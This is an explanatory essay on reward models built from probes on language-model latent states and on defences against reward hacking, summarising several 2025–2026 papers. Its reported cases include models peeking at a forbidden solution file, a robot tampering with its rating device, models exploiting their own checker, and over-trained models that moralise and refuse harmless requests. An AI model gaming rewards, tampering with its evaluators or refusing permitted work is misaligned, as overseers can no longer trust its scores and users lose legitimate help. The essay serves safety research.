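Suppose a reward model scores how neatly a robot parks by applying fixed weights w = (0.8, 0.6) to the two entries of the robot's latent state. The first entry tracks how straight the robot stands. The second responds to sunlight, and its weight is positive only because most neat attempts in the labelled examples happened in daylight.

| What happens | z | Reward | Better parking? |
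|---|---|---|---|
| The robot parks crookedly in the shade | (0.5, 0) | 0.40 | – |
| It parks neatly in the shade | (1, 0) | 0.80 | Yes |
| It parks crookedly in the sun | (0.5, 0.8) | 0.88 | No |
| It parks crookedly in the shade, but training has changed z | (0.82, 0.24) | 0.80 | No |

Parking in the sun exploits a mistake in the reward model that an owner could discover by watching the robot. A change in z is harder to notice because the robot's behaviour and camera images stay the same.

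Training can cause such a change directly if it adjusts the network to increase w·z. The reward rises fastest when z moves in the direction of w. Since w has length 1, a step of 0.1 in that direction moves z from (0.5, 0) to (0.58, 0.06) and raises the reward from 0.4 to 0.5. After four steps, the crooked attempt earns 0.8.

This does no harm if every attempt gains equally. If z for the neat attempt moves by the same amount, its reward rises to 1.2, which is still 0.4 higher than the crooked one's, so a method that compares attempts would learn the same thing as before. It does harm when bad attempts gain more than good ones.

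### What moves during training

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate two effects of training on such a score. For a language model that writes an answer y with probability p(y), the average reward changes with the network's weights as follows:

∇E[r] = E[r(z)·∇log p(y)] + E[∇r(z)]

The left-hand term makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The right-hand term changes the reward of an answer the model has already written, by changing z. A designer can drop the right-hand term by treating each reward as a fixed number, as reinforcement learning usually does. But training can still shift z as a side effect, because the same weights produce both z and the answers. The designer can prevent this by having the reward model read z from a frozen copy of the network as it processes the learner's answers.

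| Reward model | Latent state it reads | Gradients into z? | Can the reward for the same answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | A frozen copy's | No | No |
| Frozen | The learner's | No | Yes, as a side effect |
| Frozen | The learner's | Yes | Yes, because training pushes it up |
| Retrained | A frozen copy's | No | Yes, at each retraining |
| Retrained | The learner's | Either | Yes, for both reasons |

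None of these designs prevents the agent from finding answers that the reward model misjudges.

How far z moves in practice varies widely. In a preliminary test for *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning had almost the same latent states as the models they started from, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998. For distilled models, which learn to imitate another model's output, the average was between 0.79 and 0.96. The researchers caution against drawing general conclusions about reinforcement learning from models that barely changed.

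### Rewards from a frozen network

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims presented as fact. One set of probes found doubtful claims in the answers of Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. The model then chose whether to maintain, retract or correct each claim. Other probes read a frozen copy of the original model and rewarded the model being trained for good retractions and corrections. A larger model with web search had labelled the examples used to fit the probes.

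The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims, and 13 from its corrections and retractions. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections and retractions into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The original model hallucinated roughly 31% less when it used the same probes and inserted its own corrections, so training on the probes' rewards accounts for only part of the 58% reduction.

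The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it hadn't simply become more cautious. Using the probes to choose the best of 256 corrections succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than using the model's own written grades. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for the larger model with web search. However, the final evaluation used much the same grading procedure as the probes' training labels, so any systematic mistake in those labels could have gone unnoticed.

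The reward model can also read the internal state of a separate, smaller network. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer science questions, each with a list of criteria for a good answer. A frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model took the question, the answer and one criterion as input, and a probe on its latent state predicted whether the answer met that criterion. GPT-4o supplied the labels for fitting the probe, which cost about $2.43, and also graded the final answers.

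| Source of the reward | Final score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.232 |
| Probe on a 0.6-billion-parameter model | 0.562 |
| Probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model | 0.643 |
| Probe on a 4-billion-parameter model | 0.588 |
| Probe on an 8-billion-parameter model | 0.506 |
| Written verdicts from the 8-billion-parameter model | 0.594 |

Judging with written verdicts took 10.7 times as long as judging with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe. People preferred the probe-trained model's answer in 72 of 100 pairs when they didn't know the source of either answer.

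The probes on larger models agreed more closely with GPT-4o on a fixed set of answers, yet they trained worse policies. Xie and colleagues suggest that these probes gave too many answers nearly the same high reward. If eight answers all score between 0.98 and 0.99, the learner gets little information about which ones to favor, even if all eight deserve high scores.

A probe can also rank answers without supplying a numerical reward. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) used a probe to pick the least and most toxic of five replies from a small model, then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%. Ranking with a text classifier instead reduced it to 11%, but this baseline had an advantage because the same classifier measured the final toxicity.

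The same paper tests a penalty that does pass gradients into z. Fine-tuning on toxic comments raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it. With one training run and 100 test prompts, a difference of three replies is weak evidence that the penalty worked.

Designers can avoid the training loop by using the reward only to choose among finished answers, as *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) does.

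### Reward models that follow the learner

A frozen reward model can become outdated as the agent starts to write new kinds of answers. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, therefore gave a reward model access to the agent's current latent states and retrained part of it after every policy update. For each prompt, they labeled the answer that the reward model scored highest as better than the one it scored lowest, and they trained on these pseudo-labels instead of new human labels.

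The table shows how often a language model judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of a reference model, after correcting for length. The model being trained was Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 22.9% |
| Frozen, reads only the text | 28.4% |
| Retrained, reads only the text | 31.0% |
| Frozen, also reads the learner's latent state | 24.4% |
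| Retrained, also reads the learner's latent state | 34.5% |

Latent states helped only when the reward model learned to use them. Without retraining, they were about as useful as random numbers, which gave a win rate of 25.4%.

Training on pseudo-labels could have reinforced the reward model's mistakes, but its accuracy on a separate set of labelled comparisons rose from the original model's 72.3% to 78.6%. This is better evidence of improvement than the rise in its own scores, which a self-confirming loop would also produce. During training, *RLFR* (2025) also uses a filtered selection of answers to update a reward computed from latent states.

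*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) compared a frozen latent state with a changing one, keeping the reward function fixed in both cases. If a change of size d in the latent state z can alter the reward by at most L·d, then a frozen copy always gives the same answer the same reward, because d = 0. For a linear probe, L is the length of w. Over 1,000 training steps, the variance of the reward was 0.002 with the frozen copy and 0.087 with the learner's own latent state. The win rates were 90.8% and 87.1%, respectively.

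These win rates call for caution because Chu reports 61.0% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct before training, while Huang and colleagues report 22.9% for the same model on the same benchmark. In both papers, though, a fixed reward function did worse when it read a latent state that kept changing.

Retraining also matters when gradients pass into z. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) penalised a model whenever a probe on its latent state detected harmful content. The model's answers remained harmful when they froze the probe, but became much less harmful when they updated it after every training step. The model trained with the updated probe rarely refused harmful requests, and often reinterpreted them as harmless ones. When asked how to make a bomb, for example, it gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. A similar method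 made another model more honest under pressure.

Outside evidence can make gradients into z safer. In *Right Makes Might*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems and added a term that pulled together the latent states of different solutions to the same problem just before the final answer. The term applied only to solutions a checker had marked correct, so a model couldn't satisfy it by making a wrong solution look right. Compared with DAPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, average accuracy on eight tests rose from 37.4% to 41.2% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 52.0% to 58.2% for one with 4 billion, and from 60.3% to 65.7% for one with 14 billion.

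### Expression shaping

An internal score can also supplement a reward that favours bad behaviour. In *expression shaping*, the designer reduces the reward when a probe detects an unwanted concept in what the model produces. Fel and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a game in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range that contained the target. A separate file held the exact target, but the model was instructed not to open it.

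A correct solution on the nth attempt earned 0.8 + 0.2/n, whether or not the model had peeked at the file. For expression shaping, the researchers found a direction v in the latent state that distinguished forbidden from permitted actions. They took the highest value of v·z in each run of the game and compared it with the other runs on the same puzzle. If s is the difference from the average in standard deviations, the new reward is

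r′ = r − 0.4s

Suppose a model peeks and solves the puzzle on its first attempt, and its internal score is two standard deviations above average. Its reward falls from 1 to 0.2. A run that solves the puzzle on the second attempt without peeking, with a score half a standard deviation below average, receives 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. The penalty shrinks when the original rewards within a group are similar and disappears when they are equal, so it has to take effect before the model learns to peek and solve the puzzle on the first attempt in every run.

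The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown. They then tested it, without further training, on chess puzzles that also came with a forbidden solution file.

| | Countdown: peeking | Countdown: honest solving | Chess: peeking | Chess: honest solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 0.15 | – | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary training | 1.00 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Shaping, learner's own latent state | near 0 | 0.96–0.98 | at most 0.004 | 0.48–0.60 |
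| Shaping, frozen model's latent state | near 0 | 0.96–0.98 | at most 0.004 | 0.71 |

Ordinary training raised peeking on Countdown to 1.00 in ten updates. A penalty based on a random direction didn't prevent this, so the information in v mattered. Discarding every run that peeked worked in only one of three training runs.

On chess, the model got better at solving puzzles as well as at leaving the file closed. Before training, it solved about 37% of the puzzles on which it didn't peek (0.26 out of 0.70), while the best shaped model solved 71%. On Countdown, however, "honest" means only that the model didn't open the file. A model could also score well by learning that the target was always the lowest number in the given range.

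It is unclear how much freezing contributed to the better chess result. When describing the experiment, the paper identifies the frozen reader as Qwen3.6-35B, a larger model than the learner, but in the results it calls the reader the frozen base model. If the reader was the larger model, its better representations may explain some of the advantage.

Fel and colleagues also used an internal score as the whole reward to make two models less harmful. The models were Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B without its usual refusals. The table shows the least harmful version of each model that kept at least 95% of its general ability and answered at least 80% of safe prompts.

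| | Harmfulness, Mistral | Safe prompts answered, Mistral | Harmfulness, Llama | Safe prompts answered, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 98% | 0.71 | 98% |
| Libon and colleagues' method | 0.16 | 98% | 0.19 | 90% |
| Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 0.01 | 86% |

The reward from a frozen copy reduced harmfulness further, but the models also refused more harmless requests. Freezing wasn't essential for the reduction. On Mistral, a regularly updated reward computed from the learner's own latent state, without passing gradients into it, also reached a harmfulness of 0.01, while the model answered 80% of safe prompts. Each setting had only one training run.

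Optimising against an internal detector can make it less informative, so researchers need to measure behaviour separately from the detector's score.

Behaviour can also deteriorate when the reward model and its latent state are both frozen. Fel and colleagues continued the frozen-copy training for 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama. Measured harmfulness stayed at 0.01, but the answers to harmful prompts became long moralising passages or strings of refusals. Mistral answered only 40% of safe prompts, and Llama only 58%. The frozen copy kept the reward for each answer constant, but the models could still learn to write bad answers that it scored highly.

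## Outside evidence as a check on the loop

Correcting a frozen reward model's mistakes requires outside evidence, such as a true label, a proof or a person's judgment. This evidence is scarce, so it matters how much is needed and where it helps most.

### How labels change the loop gain

Suppose a fraction q of an agent's updates use a correct outside label, and the rest use the agent's own signal. A correct label carries none of the old error into the next round, so on average each round performs

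x ← (1 − q)(c + g·x)

When a fraction q of updates use labels, the loop gain falls from g to (1 − q)g. With g = 1.1, labels stop the runaway growth once q exceeds 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%. With q = 20% and c = 0.1, the gain is 0.88 and the error settles at 0.08/0.12 ≈ 0.67. A loop with a gain of 2 needs labels on more than half of its updates.

This calculation assumes that the labels cover the updates where the errors occur. Suppose the robot's runaway errors all occur in one dark corridor, which accounts for a tenth of its updates, and its owner labels only updates from lit corridors. Labels may still cover 20% of all updates, but in the dark corridor q is zero, so the gain stays at 1.1 and the error keeps growing. If the owner labelled only updates from the dark corridor, labels on just under 1% of all updates would bring the gain there below one.

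Shared parameters can help, because a label from one corridor may correct estimates in another. But they can also spread errors, so a designer can't rely on them. Of the methods described earlier, target networks slow an error down and conservative values lower doubtful estimates, but neither identifies which estimates are wrong.

### Buying labels where votes look wrong

In majority-vote training, labels are most needed where the vote is wrong. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, first tested whether wrong votes cause the collapse described earlier. They trained models on true labels, on all the votes, and on votes with the wrong ones masked, so that those problems had no effect on training. Training on all the votes collapsed, but training with the wrong votes masked stayed stable.

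Masking requires the true answer to every problem, so it is useful for diagnosis but not as a practical training method. Still, it shows that a model can train stably on its own votes if something removes the wrong ones. It also suggests that wrong votes do more harm over a long run than Wilson and colleagues could measure in 20 steps.

The practical method, CARE, obtains true labels for 20% of problems, giving priority to those where a label would change the update most. The update depends on each response's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight responses answer 12, two answer 15, and two give other answers, and 15 is correct. Rewarding the majority answer gives the 12s an advantage of +1 and all the others −1. Rewarding the true answer gives the 15s +1.73 and all the others −0.58. The distance between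 the two lists of eight advantages is 5.0, close to the maximum of 5.7.

If none of the eight responses were correct, the true label would set every advantage to zero, and the distance would be 2.8. The label would prevent a harmful update but wouldn't provide a useful one. If the vote is already right, the distance is zero and the label doesn't change the update.

CARE can't calculate this distance before it buys the label, so it trains two small classifiers to predict it. They use the model's latent states, the lengths of the responses and how the answers are split. Each round has four steps:

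1. The model answers each problem eight times, and the program takes a vote.
2. The first classifier estimates how likely each vote is to be right. CARE keeps the most trustworthy votes, usually a quarter of them, and reduces their influence in proportion to the remaining doubt.
3. The second classifier predicts the distance for the other problems, and CARE buys labels for those with the highest predictions.
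4. CARE drops the remaining problems from the update and trains both classifiers on the new labels.

The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Votes only | 20% labelled at random | 20% chosen by CARE | All labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

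Labeling randomly chosen votes barely helped. If 40 of 100 votes are wrong, 20 random labels fix about eight wrong votes and confirm about 12 correct ones, so the model still trains on about 32 wrong votes.

Much of CARE's advantage probably comes from dropping problems from training. Wang and colleagues also tested a selector that used the true answers to find the largest distances. On the 4-billion-parameter model, this selector reached 35.0%, less than CARE, although its choice of labels was better informed. Unlike CARE, it kept training on the votes for all the unlabelled problems. The other selection methods also improved when the researchers removed those votes and trained only on the acquired labels.

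The clearest case is a set of logic puzzles, on which the smallest model scored 3.6% with votes only, 21.0% with CARE and 20.9% with all labels. CARE matched full labelling with a fifth of the labels. This involved no self-training on votes, because the researchers had set the share of trusted votes to zero for this model.

CARE assumes that a model's internal state and the pattern of its answers reveal where it is wrong. It requests labels only for problems where the first classifier rates the model's answer as unreliable. If the model gives the same wrong answer eight times and the classifier rates it as reliable, CARE never requests the label that would expose the mistake. Labeling a few problems where the classifier rates the answer as reliable would test for this.

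### A small labelled set as an anchor

Sometimes a designer starts with a small set of labels and can't buy more during training. *Less Data Approximates More* (Ma, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies this in cybersecurity, where expert labels are expensive. Its method, HyTuning, combines 100 worked solutions with 3,000 unlabelled questions. It trains the model to imitate the solutions and applies the self-certainty reward described earlier to the model's own answers.

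For a question that has a worked solution, HyTuning decides how much to trust the internal reward by measuring whether the model's reasoning made it more confident in its final answer ŷ. Over T steps of reasoning, the measure is

P = (1/T) Σ max(0, log pₜ(ŷ) − log pₜ₋₁(ŷ))

where pₜ(ŷ) is the probability of the answer given the first t steps. If that probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.8, P is 0.69. If it is 0.8 throughout, P is zero, because the reasoning added nothing. The internal reward then gets the weight

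w = α(1 − e^(−τP))

and imitation gets 1 − w. With α = τ = 1, the rising example gives each half the weight, and the flat one relies entirely on the worked solution.

The measure is more useful for flagging weak reasoning than for confirming good reasoning. Four experts found that poorly supported reasoning was concentrated among answers with a low P, but a high P didn't reliably indicate good reasoning.

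| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | Average accuracy on four tests |
|---|---|
| None | 39.8% |
| 100 worked solutions only | 47.8% |
| Internal reward only | 49.4% |
| HyTuning | 54.1% |
| HyTuning with all the worked solutions | 56.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with all the labels | 57.0% |

HyTuning had an advantage over the two methods it combines, because it used both sets of data while each of those methods used only one. A fairer comparison is with a version that used both sets but weighted imitation and the internal reward equally. That version did worse than the internal reward alone, so adding outside evidence doesn't automatically help.

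The adaptive weight's effect is harder to explain, because the weight applies to few of the questions. Besides using 100 worked solutions, HyTuning pairs 5% of the unlabelled questions with meaningless targets to prevent overfitting, so the weight covers about 250 of 3,100 questions. The model trains on the rest using the internal reward alone. The worked solutions can reduce errors on those questions only through shared parameters, which assumes that 100 examples cover the kinds of mistakes the model makes elsewhere.

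The choice of examples also mattered. On two of the three cybersecurity tests, 100 solutions selected for quality worked as well as 1,000. But even after HyTuning, 4 of the model's 25 most confident answers on one test were wrong. Ma and colleagues recommend using the method to complement human review, not replace it.

### Votes that need a proof

In some fields, a program can supply the outside evidence. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The model answers a problem eight times, and the most common answer becomes the candidate. Other programs translate the problem and the candidate into Lean and look for a proof. If they find one, responses with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Only the candidate is checked, so each problem needs one check however many different answers the model gives.

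A failed check is harder to handle, because the answer may be wrong or the programs may have failed to prove a correct one. JURY-RL then shifts reward to the minority answers. If α is the share of responses that gave the majority answer, a minority response earns

α(z − z̄) + 0.01α²

For each minority response, z is the share of the other minority responses that agree with it, and z̄ is the average of z over the minority. Responses with the majority answer receive −0.01α + 0.01α².

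Suppose five responses answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 9, and the check fails to prove 12. Each 15 earns 0.108, each 12 earns −0.002 and the 9 earns −0.204. The rewards add up to zero. JURY-RL therefore stops rewarding the unproved majority answer, but it rewards the most common of the remaining answers, which nobody has checked either. If 12 was correct but the programs failed to prove it, training moves the model towards 15.

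The next table gives average scores on nine tests of mathematics, code and general ability.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.0% | 28.0% | 29.5% |
| Votes without a check | 32.6% | 30.9% | 41.4% |
| Check; no reward if it fails | 33.5% | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Check; majority rewarded even if it fails | 28.3% | 30.6% | 34.2% |
| JURY-RL | 35.4% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
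| True labels | 35.6% | 31.5% | 43.9% |

JURY-RL did about as well as training on true labels, without any human-written answers. However, one result is a reason for caution about the smaller differences. By the paper's formula, rewarding the majority whether or not the check succeeds should be identical to voting without a check, yet the two differ by more than seven points on Qwen2.5-7B. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that rewarding an unproved majority is harmful, but if the two methods are identical, the cause must be some other difference between the runs, such as when each one collapsed.

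The method assumes that a checker exists and that it checks the right statement. Lean is very reliable, but a faulty translation can lead to a valid proof of something other than the original claim. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers that passed the check were correct, and 88.0% of correct answers passed. With a language model as judge, the figures were 75.9% and 96.1%. For a training loop, accepting a wrong answer is usually worse than rejecting a correct one, because the reward then reinforces the wrong answer.

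### When the model checks its own work

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. In the game Countdown, a player given the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26 may need several attempts to find 3 × 7 + 5, but can confirm it with two operations. He et al. used this difference to test self-verification. They trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 Countdown problems. After writing a solution, each model received a second prompt asking whether the solution used each number exactly once and reached the target, and answered "True" or "False".

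The reward was most likely the model's own verdict, although the paper is ambiguous. One sentence describes using the true scoring function to compute reward scores. Elsewhere, though, the paper calls the self-verification reward the "proxy reward used during training" and lists training on the true score as a separate condition. It also tracks *reward accuracy*, the share of rewards that match the true score, which would always be 100% if the true score were the reward.

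Both models reached higher accuracy this way than with the trajectory-level entropy reward. The paper also plots results from training on true scores but gives no figure for the remaining gap. Reward accuracy fell around step 200 as the model began to exploit its own checker, but then recovered and stayed above 0.5 while the true score kept rising. He and colleagues conclude that the model was learning to solve the problems and that the reward resisted hacking.

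The rise in the true score supports the first conclusion, but the recovery in reward accuracy is weaker evidence for the second. If the checker answers "True" to nearly everything, its accuracy roughly equals the share of solutions that are correct. If that share rises from 40% to 60%, the checker's accuracy rises by about as much, even if the checker hasn't improved.

Self-verification assumes that the model can check answers more reliably than it can solve problems, and that training doesn't damage this ability. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts. A version already tuned to follow instructions succeeded with both, and its accuracy rose from just above 60% to more than 80%.

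He et al. classify self-verification as an external reward. But the verdict comes from the network being trained, so it isn't outside evidence in the sense used here. In Countdown, a few lines of code could check the arithmetic without relying on the network's judgment.

### Evaluators the agent can influence

All the methods so far assume that the agent can't influence the source of the evidence. In 2020, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind proposed *decoupled approval* for cases where it can. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks the evaluator to rate the other. Training then makes the rated action more or less likely, depending on the rating.

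Suppose the robot can either drive to its charger or tamper with the rating device. Its owner would honestly rate driving to the charger 1 and tampering 0. Tampering adds 5 to the rating the device sends at that moment, and the robot currently tampers 20% of the time.

| | Rating for driving | Rating for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary: the owner rates the action taken | 1 | 5 |
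| Decoupled: the owner rates a separate action | 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2 | 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1 |

With decoupling, tampering raises both average ratings by the same amount, so driving stays ahead by 1. Like current-reward-function planning, this removes the incentive to tamper instead of detecting tampering. Uesato and colleagues proved that decoupling works for a broad class of ways to corrupt feedback, and tested it in a simulated 3D world where agents could interfere with the objects that carried their feedback. Standard agents learned to tamper, while agents trained with decoupled approval learned the intended task.

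The evaluator must be able to judge an action without seeing its results, because the agent may never carry it out. The rating also has to account for later consequences, since the agent doesn't add up rewards over time. These requirements are hard to meet in long tasks.

Decoupled approval can tolerate some kinds of influence by the agent over its evaluator, but not all. Suppose tampering instead persuades the owner that tampering is good, so that it adds 5 only to ratings of tampering. If the robot tampers with probability p, the average rating for tampering is 5p, while driving still gets 1. Training therefore discourages tampering when p is below 20%, but encourages it when p is above 20%. Encouraging it raises p, which raises later ratings of tampering and restores the self-reinforcing loop.

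### Discounting doubtful rewards

If no further evidence is available, an agent can still rely less on rewards that look doubtful. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each action by

J = μ / [1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ)]

Here μ is the average of five value estimates, σₘ is their spread, and σₕ is the spread of ratings from three simulated people. The experiments used λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, so the denominator was 1 + σₘ + σₕ. An action valued at 12 with a total spread of 2 scores 4, while an action valued at 5 with no spread scores 5. Penalties on imagined rollouts are based on the same idea.

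In the main test, an agent moved around a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode, each step subtracted 0.1, and three traps gave a reward of 4 each time the agent entered them, although the designer didn't want it there. Over 100 episodes, a standard deep Q-network entered traps 4,289.5 times on average, about once every two steps. The discounting agent entered them 274 times, 93.6% fewer. Another table in the paper lists much lower counts for a grid of the same size, 141 and 10, but a similar percentage reduction.

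The discounting agent entered fewer traps, but it must have reached the goal only rarely. Its average reward was 1.2 per episode, including about 11 from the traps it still entered. The steps of a full episode subtracted only 8, so an agent that regularly reached the goal would have earned well over 10. The grid experiments did not include an agent trained on the true reward, so they don't show how much the caution reduced performance.

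The method assumes that uncertainty is high where the reward is wrong, and the test was partly set up to make this true. One simulated person gave ratings with a standard deviation of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 everywhere else, so the extra noise marked the traps. But the extra noise doesn't explain the whole effect. On a smaller grid, discounting by the spread of the value estimates alone reduced trap visits from 16.2 to 4, while discounting by the spread of the ratings alone reduced them to 9. Using both reduced them to about zero.

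The formula also goes wrong when values are negative. An action valued at −10 with a total spread of 4 scores −2, which beats an action valued at −3 with no spread. Singha proves that more uncertainty lowers the score only for positive values.

Like the earlier penalties for disagreement, the discount misses shared mistakes and can discourage good actions the agent has rarely tried. A true label would show whether an uncertain reward is wrong, so high uncertainty is often a better reason to ask for a label than to avoid the action.
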